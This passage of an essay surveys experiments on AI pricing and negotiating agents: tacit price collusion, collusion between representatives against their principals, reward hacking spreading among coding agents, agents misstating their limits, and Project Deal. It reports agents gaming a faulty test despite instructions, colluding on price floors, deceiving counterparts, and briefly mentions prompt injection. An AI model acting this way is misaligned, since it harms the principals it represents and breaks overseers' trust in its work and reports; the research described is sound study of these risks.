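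The numbers in this market show why high prices can last. Each unit costs $1. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, who used the same market to test nine models, put the competitive price at about $1.47 and the price that maximizes the two firms' joint profit at about $1.92. The demand formula gives these profits per period:

| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
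| Both charge $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| First firm cuts to $1.66 | $41 | $20 |
| Both charge $1.47 | $22 | $22 |

A firm that undercuts its rival gains $7 once. If the rival retaliates and both end up charging $1.47, the firm then loses about $12 in every later period. Undercutting is therefore the best choice in the last period, or in a market that opens only once, but a poor choice when hundreds of periods remain.

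In experiments by Fish and her coauthors, GPT-4 agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes to the prompt had a large effect. When the prompt mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. When it repeated the goal of profit, the firms earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's low price by keeping their own prices low for several periods. When the researchers replaced some agents' written reasoning with passages about avoiding price wars, those agents charged more. The basic result held in a later test with the much newer GPT-5.2.

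In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions that would break this pattern. Their agents mostly ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents were told to value future profits, while "short-sighted" ones pursued immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
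| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more price data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The rise with a third seller is surprising, since more competitors usually mean lower prices. Part of the explanation may be that prices had more room to rise. In Lee and Park's market, the joint-profit price is about 31 percent above the competitive price with two firms and 46 percent above it with three. Even so, high prices did not last with five sellers.

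Using models of different sizes did almost nothing to restore competition, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Two supermarkets therefore couldn't show that their agents were competing just because one had bought a larger model.

How a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as the model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) used a harsher market, in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every sale. Agents that saw the full history of their rival's prices and chose a new price every period could keep prices high against copies of themselves. When agents saw only summaries and chose a mix of prices for 25 periods at a time, prices between copies fell towards the competitive level. In some pairs of different agents, one ended up holding its price high while the other stayed just below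 it.

Agents can also limit competition by dividing up a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language-model firms split several products between them without exchanging messages. Agents that can communicate may collude more openly. In the simulated auctions of *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post, models with an optional chat channel used it to propose price floors, although nobody had told them to collude.

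These experiments show that high prices can arise in small, stable markets where sellers watch each other closely, but not how often this happens in real markets, where costs change and new competitors arrive. The legal position is also less clear than with MultiPlan, because if separate agents keep prices high only by watching each other, there may be no agreement for a court to punish, even though customers lose.

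### Why a single bargain is different

None of this carries over directly to a negotiation between a pedestrian and a driver's insurer. Retaliation can't discourage a tough demand if the parties never meet again, and Keppo and colleagues' short-sighted pairs priced competitively for much the same reason. The pedestrian and the insurer also aren't competing sellers, who can both gain by charging a customer more. Any extra money the pedestrian gets in the settlement comes from the insurer.

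Secrecy can also make collusion harder. Shops display their prices, whereas settlements and supply contracts are usually confidential. A supermarket that secretly offers an orchard an extra dollar a box may win its apples before the other chains find out, and they can't retaliate if they never learn of the offer. Unequal access to price data had a similar effect on Keppo and colleagues' agents, cutting the price increase from 22 to 7 percent. An intermediary that reported offers to every chain would remove this protection.

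Agents can deal with each other repeatedly even if their principals don't. One company's agent might represent thousands of pedestrians against the same insurer's agent. If the companies let their agents remember earlier cases, or trained new versions on the results, the agents could develop habits of retaliation or restraint that no single client would have chosen. A pedestrian could then get a worse settlement because the company wanted easier negotiations for its next client.

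### Representatives that serve each other

Lawyers for opposing clients sometimes cooperate in ways that benefit both clients, and sometimes put their own interests first. AI representatives could do either, but it is hard to find published tests of whether two AI representatives collude against their own principals.

Most research on agents' loyalty studies how they deal with hostile counterparties rather than whether they collude. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) is about an agent that keeps its principal's secrets and holds its position while someone else flatters or pressures it. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trains agents to control what they disclose, using a counterparty that tries to infer useful information from their messages. An agent could pass both kinds of test and still be too generous to a friendly copy of itself.

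*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) studies competing agents that are offered a secret way to cooperate, which works only if both accept. One model's refusals blocked most of the alliances that others sought. That is encouraging for negotiations between different models, but if both representatives run on a model that accepts, there is no refusal to protect anyone.

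The companies around an agent can also profit from its weaknesses. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes a simulation in which a shopping platform and its sellers learned separately to exploit shopping agents' biases, such as a strong preference for products at the top of the page. The effect disappeared only when the agents no longer had the biases. The shopping agents were simple formulas based on measurements of real models. They took no part in the collusion, but their owners still lost money.

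The best evidence that agents might pick up disloyal habits from each other is indirect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six commercial models. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade them to cheat by writing code just to pass that test, but they could report the fault.

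When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, each agent could read a file of its teammates' earlier work. Once the file contained a cheat that the system had accepted, 94 percent of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the file still cheated.

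Similar habits could spread among negotiators. Suppose a company lets new agents read logs of past negotiations, including one in which an agent revealed its principal's lowest price and closed the deal in two minutes. If the company's software recorded that negotiation as a success, other agents might also reveal their principals' lowest prices, even though they were instructed to keep them secret.

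The comparison is closest when no honest agreement is possible. In Vaid's experiments, cheating was the only way to pass the faulty test. Similarly, if a dispute has no bargaining range, two agents that earn credit for every settlement can succeed only by betraying at least one principal. Where a range exists, the agents can settle honestly and should be less likely to follow a bad example.

Several results suggest that this copying is not inevitable. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid warns that this may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a rival model did. Cheating spread through networks of 256 agents on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's written notes,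 most of the predecessor's tendency to cheat on a new problem disappeared. The agents were programmers on the same team, and Vaid had usually planted the first cheat. Nobody knows whether agents on opposite sides of a negotiation would copy each other.

### Telling collusion from similar reasoning

Two copies of a model may behave alike without cooperating. If both representatives in the pedestrian's case are working with a range of $40,000 to $80,000, both may suggest $60,000 because it is the obvious midpoint. Similarity can even produce high prices. Bichler and colleagues found that two copies of UCB, a simple program that learns only from its own profits, kept prices close to the maximum. This may be because identical programs try the same prices at the same time, so neither learns how profitable undercutting the other would be.

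The most informative test of pricing agents is to make one cut its price and watch how the others respond. If they match the cut, that could be ordinary competition. A stronger sign of collusion is that they go below the price that would earn them the most that day and later return together to the old level, because giving up profit that way makes sense only as a means of influencing a rival. Experimenters can also make the agents plan less far ahead, hide rivals' prices or replace one agent with a different program. If the threat of retaliation was keeping prices high, these changes should lower them.

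A test of AI representatives should vary what the agent is told about its counterpart. The experimenter could repeat the same sequence of offers, attributing them sometimes to a copy of the agent and sometimes to a human or another company's model. Since the offers are identical, an agent that gave up more to its supposed copy would be favoring it. If the agent gave up the same amount each time, any gentle bargaining between copies would be better explained by their similar reasoning.

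The experimenter should also measure what both principals gain. When an agreement inside the bargaining range covers only money, the other principal gains whatever a soft agent gives up. Both principals can lose if, for example, the agents overlook a second issue, incur unnecessary fees, or settle when both would have done better at trial. To check whether agents serve their supplier, the experimenter could compare versions trained to maximize the number of settlements with versions trained only on their principals' gains.

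The agents' written reasoning is not enough to establish whether they are colluding. Lee and Park found that one model's reasoning could closely match its pricing while its prices stayed above the competitive level.

Courts can't rerun a market with a different program, so they need other evidence. In the MultiPlan case, the providers have asked for phone records and text messages that could show how often MultiPlan and the insurers were in contact. In a case about AI representatives, the equivalent would be the supplier's training data, its sales messages, and any records of one client's limits reaching another client's agent. Records of clients who changed the agent's default offers would also help. If a supermarket consistently got more apples by raising its offers while its rivals kept the default, that would suggest the rivals were losing business for no obvious independent reason, although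 some may never have changed the settings.

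## Experiments that set AI negotiators against each other

Even without colluding, AI representatives can fail their principals by bargaining badly. Researchers have measured this by setting agents against each other and writing both sides' goals and limits themselves. If two agents have equivalent instructions and one keeps getting better prices, the difference probably comes from the model rather than a user's skill at instructing it. But a differently worded prompt might suit a different model, so these results only describe how a model behaves under one set of instructions.

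### Price gaps and basic errors

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had agents haggle over cars, electronics and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and only the buyer's agent knew the buyer's budget. Budgets ranged from 20 percent below wholesale cost, where no sensible deal was possible, to 20 percent above the retail price. Nine models played both roles in negotiations of up to 30 rounds.

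The table shows what happened when DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models, negotiated against itself or a weaker model. It covers 39 cases that every pairing completed.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Discount from retail price | Change in amount paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
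| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |

Weak sellers lost much more than weak buyers, partly because the retail price limited what a buyer could lose. Two R1 agents agreed on a discount of only 6.1 percent, so a buyer who got no discount would have paid about 6.5 percent more. A seller could lose its whole profit margin. If an item cost the seller $70 and would have sold for $94, a price 14 percent lower would cut the profit from $24 to about $11.

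OpenAI's o3 got the best prices as both buyer and seller but closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 made the largest total profit as a seller.

Some agents also broke explicit limits. Buyers running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded their budgets in 11.8 percent of cases, compared with 1.7 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Sellers running on Qwen2.5-7B accepted less than wholesale cost in 7.9 percent of cases. Buyers running on several weaker models paid more than the retail price when their budgets allowed it, often after the seller had asked for their budget and they had revealed it.

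Buyers with the largest budgets got discounts almost nine percentage points smaller than buyers with the smallest budgets did. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because a buyer who can't afford the retail price can only complete deals at a discount. But an agent that treats a spending limit as a measure of what an item is worth will overpay for any principal who sets a generous limit.

Basic errors have become rarer as newer models have replaced older ones. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When both agents ran on their company's oldest model, one side accepted a deal at a loss in 19.2 percent of negotiations. The rate was 0.6 percent for mid-range models and zero for the flagships. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models that did not reason step by step before answering, accounted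 for nearly all the losses. Buyers made most of the errors. They had to estimate how much of an order they could resell, while sellers only had to check that the payment covered their costs.

Even a recently released model can try to accept a bad deal. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price worse than no deal in 8.9 percent of negotiations when they didn't know the other side's limit, but never when they did. They knew their own limit in both situations, which was all they needed to reject those offers.

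### Measuring agents against ideal play

Avoiding losses is a low standard. Liang and Xu also compared their agents with a Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium, which describes how two ideal bargainers behave when at least one has private information. Each follows a complete plan that always picks the best move given its current beliefs, and each draws the right conclusions from the other's moves. For example, if only a buyer with weak demand would make a certain offer, a seller who receives it concludes that demand is weak.

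In their game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate the order size and total payment. Only the buyer knows whether customers will want about 80 units or about 40, and the seller considers these equally likely. With the best order size, the two sides have roughly $2,160 to share if demand is high and $960 if it is low. A buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend demand is low, because the seller would then expect less money. A buyer with low demand can prove it by proposing an order too small for a high-demand buyer to want to copy.

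Ideal bargainers settle all this in one or two rounds. The agents took about three.

| Agents | Rounds | Share of possible gains | Share after a penalty for delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagship models | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Mid-range models | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Oldest models | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| Equilibrium | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |

Before the penalty, the agents agreed in 98.9 percent of negotiations and missed only 4.6 percent of the possible gains. Poor contract terms, such as the wrong order size, caused most of that loss, and failed deals caused about a quarter.

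Delay caused much larger losses. Under the agents' instructions, profit shrank with each round, so with a discount factor of 0.9, a $1,000 profit agreed in the third round counted as $810. By this measure, delay alone destroyed 21 to 34 percent of the possible gains, depending on how impatient the two sides were, and wiped out the flagships' advantage. Liang and Xu treat the penalty as a stress test. Real agents can exchange offers in seconds, so the loss would be this large only if each round took significant time, for example because a manager had to approve it.

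The extra rounds came partly from weak opening offers. Sellers who moved first proposed 60 units on average, halfway between the two likely levels of demand. A deal for 60 units would waste about $365 whether demand was high or low. An ideal seller would open with an offer that a high-demand buyer would accept at once and a low-demand buyer would counter with a smaller order. The agents had the numbers to work this out, but they seem to have started from a reasonable-looking average and adjusted.

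### Even splits and generous offers

The agents also split the gains much more evenly than the equilibrium predicts. When the buyer is much less patient than the seller, an ideal seller exploits this and leaves the buyer about 13 percent of the gains, but the agents' buyers got 40 percent. When the seller was less patient, buyers should have got 91 percent but got only 71. All nine models pulled the result towards an even split, which helps a principal in a weak position and hurts one in a strong position.

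The split of the gains also depended on which company made the model. When both agents ran on the same model, buyers received an average of 40 percent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. With Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, the buyer received 91 percent. Qwen3-Max was a poor seller, however, keeping only 27 percent of the gains when it sold to the other two flagships. A firm that tested an agent only against itself could easily mistake weak selling for skilled buying.

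Between models from the same company, the stronger one did better as both buyer and seller. GPT-5.2 earned $931 per deal when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 when selling to GPT-5.2.

People also tend towards even exchanges, but for different reasons and in a different way. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people traded colored chips in groups of three. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had private values for the other colors. Someone who valued blue chips at 20 cents could sell them for green ones to someone who valued them at 90 cents, and both would gain. Each player could propose three trades. The experimenters then gave the same starting positions to groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and groups of "Bayesian agents".

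A Bayesian agent here is a program written for this one game. It keeps a list of values the other players might have, crosses out those that don't fit the trades they have accepted or refused, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain. It assumes that the others will accept any trade that benefits them immediately, so it is not an equilibrium player.

The Bayesian agents captured 74 to 80 percent of the possible gains, even though other players refused many of their demanding proposals. In the three-color version, people captured 59 percent and GPT-4o captured 62 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro captured less than 46 percent in every version.

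GPT-4o matched people's results but traded differently. Both language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and some of their proposals would have left the proposer worse off. People mostly offered one chip for one chip. Qian and colleagues interpret this as following "unwritten" fairness rules, and many participants said they had tried to be fair or cooperative. But chips of different colors had different values, so trading equal numbers of chips did not mean equal gains, and one for one is also the easiest trade to think about.

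The models' generosity did little harm to their groups because different kinds of player never met, so another copy of the same model received whatever an agent gave away. A principal whose agent offered a Bayesian agent five chips for one would probably have done badly. Both language models date from 2024, and their successors behave differently in some respects, but the tendency to make agreeable offers also appears in newer experiments.

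### Knowing more without gaining from it

An agent that learns the other side's limit ought to get a better price. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested this in *Used Car Salesbots?*, using the split-the-difference rule that Chatterjee and Samuelson studied. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent had up to six rounds to submit figures that met, and each could send a message with its figure. In some negotiations, one agent knew both limits while the other knew only the range containing its opponent's limit.

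The agent that didn't know its opponent's limit did better, taking between 58 and 70 percent of the gains with all five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It did better because it opened more aggressively. An agent that knows the other side will pay at most $80,000 has little reason to demand $90,000, but one that doesn't know might demand it and then concede from a higher starting point. Uninformed agents opened beyond their opponent's true limit in about two-thirds of cases. Informed agents opened more gently and conceded more than they did when both sides knew everything. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this to Schelling's point that weakness can be a strength in bargaining.

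Agents also failed to benefit from knowing the other side's priorities. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents running on Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, such as price, warranty and delivery date. The researchers scored each side's result from 0, its walk-away point, to 1, its ideal. When only the seller's agent learned the buyer's priorities, the buyer's score rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's agent identified the priorities correctly in its written reasoning, but then tended to concede on them without asking for enough in return. Requiring both agents to state before each offer what they would give and what they wanted back did not make their deals more efficient. When both knew each other's priorities, this requirement raised the share of failed negotiations from 13 to 20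 percent.

These results weaken Eidenmüller's forecast that better-informed firms will capture most of the gains, at least for firms that give the information to a general-purpose model. The advantage he describes might return if a firm instead gave the information to a program that calculates the best offer and used the language model only to communicate with the other side.

The car negotiations also show why an agent's ability to discuss many issues may not help much. With ten terms to negotiate, the agents had plenty of possible trades that would benefit both sides. But when a seller's agent gave up its preferred model or interior, it got almost exactly the same price as when the buyer's agent gave way.

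### First offers, tone and misleading claims

In those car negotiations, the final price followed the first price mentioned much more closely than it followed how much either side cared about price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) likewise reports that higher opening prices led to higher final prices, and that prices were lower when the buyer made the first offer.

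Moving first does not always help, though. In Liang and Xu's experiments, where agents had up to ten rounds, the split was almost the same whether the buyer or the seller went first. The advantage is greatest when the other side has little chance to reply. When Erdogan and colleagues allowed only one offer and one response, and both sides knew each other's limits, a seller's agent on GPT-5.1 took 97 percent of the gains when it moved first and less than 1 percent when it moved second. A responder who cannot counter does better to accept any small gain, so this result is not a bias. With six messages, most models moved closer to an even split, but agents on Grok 4.7, from xAI, still let the first mover take nearly everything.

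Shopping agents have a related tendency to accept the first seller who answers. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), every model favored the first proposal it received, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* cites those experiments as showing that answering quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. Newer models may be less prone to this, but a principal would struggle to notice the problem, because an agent that stops at the first offer never sees what other sellers would have offered.

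An opponent's tone can lead AI negotiators to accept worse deals, even when it gives them accurate information. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models against a simulated opponent whose prices followed fixed formulas, while a separate model wrote its messages. In some versions, the wording accurately hinted at whether the opponent was conciliatory or aggressive. All 13 models got a smaller share of the gains when these hints were present, by up to 6 percentage points, and most did worst against an opponent that applied pressure. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to agents conceding too much in response to friendly messages. The effect shrank when agents could see the historical prices of real products, which gave them more reliable information than tone.

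The agents mislead each other too. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how truthful agents were about their own limits, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness. Agents that kept quiet about their limits would have scored 2, but informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, so they usually made misleading statements. Claude Opus 4.7 scored lowest overall. In one negotiation over a cheap grocery item, it represented the seller and claimed a minimum price about $1 above the true one. A second model classed more statements as lies, so the exact scores depend on the judge, but both models ranked the experiments in almost the same order.

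The informed agents that made misleading claims in those experiments gained little from them and still ended up with the smaller share. Opponents sometimes caught the claims. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced" although the offer raised GPT-5.1's own share from 27 to 93 percent. The other agent objected, and they reached a more even deal.

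### How the agents compare with equilibrium bidders

Bargaining theory predicts that parties with private limits will exaggerate so much that some worthwhile deals fail. This prediction rests on Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which doesn't apply to Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiments, where the agents agreed at least 97.5 percent of the time. The sellers' possible limits all lay below the buyers', so both sides knew that a deal would benefit them.

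Failures return when the two sides' possible limits overlap. Erdogan and colleagues tested agents in markets where either side's limit could be anywhere from 20 to 100, and told them only that a mutually beneficial price existed. Two GPT-5.1 agents with four messages still failed to find one in 30 percent of cases, and two Grok 4.7 agents with six messages failed in 20 percent.

Revealing everyone's limits sometimes made failure more likely. In the same researchers' auctions, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one final price. Software paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint if the bid at least matched the asking price.

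| Model | Gains captured when agents knew only the ranking of values | Gains captured when they knew the exact values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 99% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 92% |

Suppose a seller's cost is 30 and a buyer's value is 90. If both agents know this, the selling agent might ask for 80 and the buying agent might offer 40, each hoping to take most of the 60 available. They then fail to trade, and both get nothing. In every model, sellers asked for more when they knew the exact values, and in nine of the ten models the agents completed fewer trades in markets where the last worthwhile trade had a wide margin. When the values are public, a wide bargaining range gives both agents more to fight over. The earlier prediction that narrow ranges cause the most failures assumed private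 values.

That result only partly supports Eidenmüller's idea that transparency would lead to equal splits. Transparency led to roughly equal splits for Claude Opus 5.5 when two agents could exchange six messages, but not for Grok 4.7. In the one-shot auctions, it destroyed about a third of the gains for both models.

General-purpose agents therefore bargain differently from both optimal bidders and cautious people. Like people, they tend towards even splits, and like the student plaintiffs in Lyon, they often settle for less than they could get. But people in Qian and colleagues' game rarely gave away as much as the language models did. An optimal bidder would not change its price because of a friendly message, or do worse after learning its opponent's limit.

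Training can make agents more aggressive. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to maximize its own side's profit. A trained buyer's agent moved the average price in its favor by about 45 percent of the bargaining range, which would be $18,000 in the injured pedestrian's case. Trained sellers moved the price in their favor by similar amounts, and with one training method the average price rose above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average. The trained agents also became less honest, although nothing in the training rewarded deception.

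When both sides used the trained model, they closed fewer deals, and their combined gains fell by up to 14 percent of the total available. The Lyon experiment suggested the same conflict between private and joint interests. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained only one small model and turned off its step-by-step reasoning, so a more capable model might learn to be demanding without losing as many deals.

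### Whether the gap between agents is closing

Leading models now differ little in basic competence. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, every model except GPT-4o-mini reached agreement in at least 95 percent of cases where a deal was possible, and almost none agreed when a deal was impossible. The prices they got still varied a lot.

| Agent | Share of the bargaining range it captured |
| --- | --- |
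| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52% |
| Simple program that concedes 30 percent of the remaining distance each time | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% |

If the pedestrian's negotiation went the same way, the difference between the best of these models and Doubao would be worth almost $7,000. Even the best model earned only about three-quarters of what an ideal strategy would have earned against that opponent. OpenAI's models improved quickly from one version to the next, but Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than the version it replaced, so the latest model will not always be a better negotiator.

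Gaps also remain among current models, and they depend on the task. In a game where two agents swapped two kinds of goods and knew only which kind the other preferred, pairs on GPT-6 Sol captured 98 percent of the possible gains, while pairs on GPT-6 Luna, from the same family, captured 69 percent. When Erdogan and colleagues gave the agents exact values, the gap narrowed from 29 percentage points to 12. Sol's result fell to 91 percent because its agents made greedier counteroffers, and Luna's rose to 79 percent.

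Language models also face competition from specialised software. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulated a freight market in which shippers and carriers negotiated prices with several partners at once, and software then matched them according to the deals they had reached. Nine language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest purpose-built negotiators and won none. The models were fairly small, able to run on a single workstation, and one did badly mainly because it answered too slowly. The result is therefore weak evidence about the best current models, but it shows that a firm may not need a language model to outbargain someone who uses a small one.

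Specialised negotiators also had weaknesses. One that had practised only in isolated negotiations beat all eight rival carriers when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce, it won a customer in 16 percent of negotiations, down from 62 percent in a balanced market, because shippers could choose a cheaper rival. Most experiments in this field pit one buyer against one seller, so they reward holding out for a good price and don't show when an agent would drive its principal's customers away.

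## Studies in which people instruct an AI to bargain for them

Researchers wrote the goals and limits for most of the agents described so far, so each agent had an exact statement of what its principal wanted. A real principal has to explain this to the agent, and may explain it badly. People could therefore get unequal results even if they all used the same model.

### Project Deal

Anthropic ran Project Deal for a week in December 2025 with 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers shaped the written instructions for their agents. Each volunteer had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what their agent had earned or spent.

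The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging system. Software gave them turns in random order, and each could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Their owners could not intervene once trading began.

Four copies of this market ran at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and people later met to exchange the goods. They didn't learn which market was real, or that the models differed, until after a survey.

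In the real market, which listed more than 500 items, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

The same items were on sale in all four markets, so Anthropic could compare what an item sold for when different models handled it. Opus earned $2.68 more per item than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each gap was about a fifth of the median price of $12. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku.

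Some individual gaps were much larger. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60 and let several buyers bid it up to $65, whereas Haiku asked for $40 and accepted $35.

The agents chose their own trading partners, so Opus may have done better partly by finding keener buyers and cheaper sellers. Anthropic warns that this could exaggerate the effect on prices. This matters less to the principal, who gains whether the better price comes from bargaining or from the choice of partner.

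### Why the weaker model's users did not notice

People rated the fairness of their deals at 4.05 when Opus represented them and 4.06 when Haiku did, on a scale from 1 to 7. They were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher.

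In ordinary life, someone who gets $38 for a broken bike has no way of knowing that another agent would have got $65. But the survey showed participants their results from all four markets, so not knowing the alternative can't be the whole explanation.

The results also differed in more than price, so a person might reasonably prefer the market in which Haiku found a book they had wanted for years, even if it overpaid by $2. The sums were small, too, since each person took part in about five deals in the real market, and at that rate Haiku's worse prices would have cost them roughly $14.

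The survey may also have missed some dissatisfaction. A majority preferred Opus (17 of 28), but with so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer it for the result to be statistically significant. The fairness scale ran from "unfair to one party" to "unfair to the other". If the two parties were the buyer and the seller, complaints from buyers and sellers represented by Haiku would have cancelled out in the average.

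Some people may have noticed the difference, but a company that checked its agents only through satisfaction surveys would have had little sign that some customers were losing a fifth of a typical price on each item. On eBay, satisfaction depended on whether people won their dispute. A price negotiation has no visible win or loss, and almost any deal inside the bargaining range can feel like a success.

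### Colleagues, small stakes and an interested evaluator

The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and one told Claude that "it's important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Strangers might be less gentle, and so might companies that lose real money on a bad deal. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Of the participants, 46 percent said they would pay for a similar service, but they worked for a company that might sell it.

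Random assignment makes the comparison between Opus and Haiku more trustworthy than the survey, because enthusiasts were equally likely to get either model. The gap between the models could still be a different size among other people.

Anthropic was also testing its own products, and it has a commercial interest in finding that its stronger model gets better deals. Academic work broadly supports the finding, though. Zhu and colleagues used no volunteers and wrote the goals themselves, and they also found that stronger models got better prices.

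In Liang and Xu's experiments, however, that advantage was reliable only between models from the same company. Project Deal compared two versions of Claude, so a buyer can't use its results to choose between different companies' agents.

### The MIT negotiation competition

Vaccaro and colleagues had people write instructions for AI negotiating agents in a competition run from MIT. An early version of their paper covers 253 entrants and about 120,000 negotiations, and a 2026 version that Liang and Xu cite covers 286 entrants and 182,812. The entrants came from more than 50 countries, mostly through LinkedIn and negotiation courses. Every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so lasting differences between agents had to come from their instructions.

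Entrants could first practice by having their agents haggle over a used lamp. They then received feedback from a trial round about a used table and had five days to refine their instructions. In the final round, each agent faced every other agent in three negotiations, one over the price of a chair, one over the terms of a lease and one over a job offer. The lease and job negotiations involved several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding on one issue in return for another. The organisers scored agents on their own gains, the two sides' combined gains, how the other side felt afterwards and how quickly they reached a deal.

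Vaccaro and colleagues had another model rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy. Warm agents reached more deals and, in negotiations over several issues, earned more points overall. But when they reached a deal, they claimed less of its value, while dominant agents claimed more.

These results are consistent because a failed negotiation earns nothing. Suppose a warm agent closes 90 of 100 negotiations and gains $50 from each, while a dominant agent closes 70 and gains $60 from each. The warm agent earns $4,500 and the dominant one earns $4,200. If the dominant agent closed 80, it would earn $4,800, more than the warm agent. The better style therefore depends on how many deals the dominant agent loses by being tough.

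Research on human negotiators had produced similar findings, but two tactics, prompt injection and making the agent reason step by step before answering, had no good human equivalent. The winning entrant combined a traditional method of preparing for negotiations with techniques specific to AI.

The organisers did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote friendly instructions may simply have written clearer ones. The results also depend on the model, GPT-4o-mini, which the organisers picked partly because it followed instructions more faithfully than the other OpenAI models they tried. It is a weak negotiator by current standards, and finished last in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Good instructions probably help a weak model that follows them closely more than a strong one that already plans ahead. Asking for step-by-step reasoning probably helps less now that leading models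 do this by default.

### Does it matter who writes the instructions?

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) also had people write instructions for agents, which then bought and sold on their behalf. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves in the same setting, even though one might expect results to become more alike when everyone uses the same model.

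To find the source of the variation, Imas and colleagues matched each person's agents with different counterparties. Some people's agents did consistently better than others', and the differences were related to the characteristics of the people who wrote the instructions. Who wrote the instructions affected the results as much as the information and code that the agents shared, and often more.

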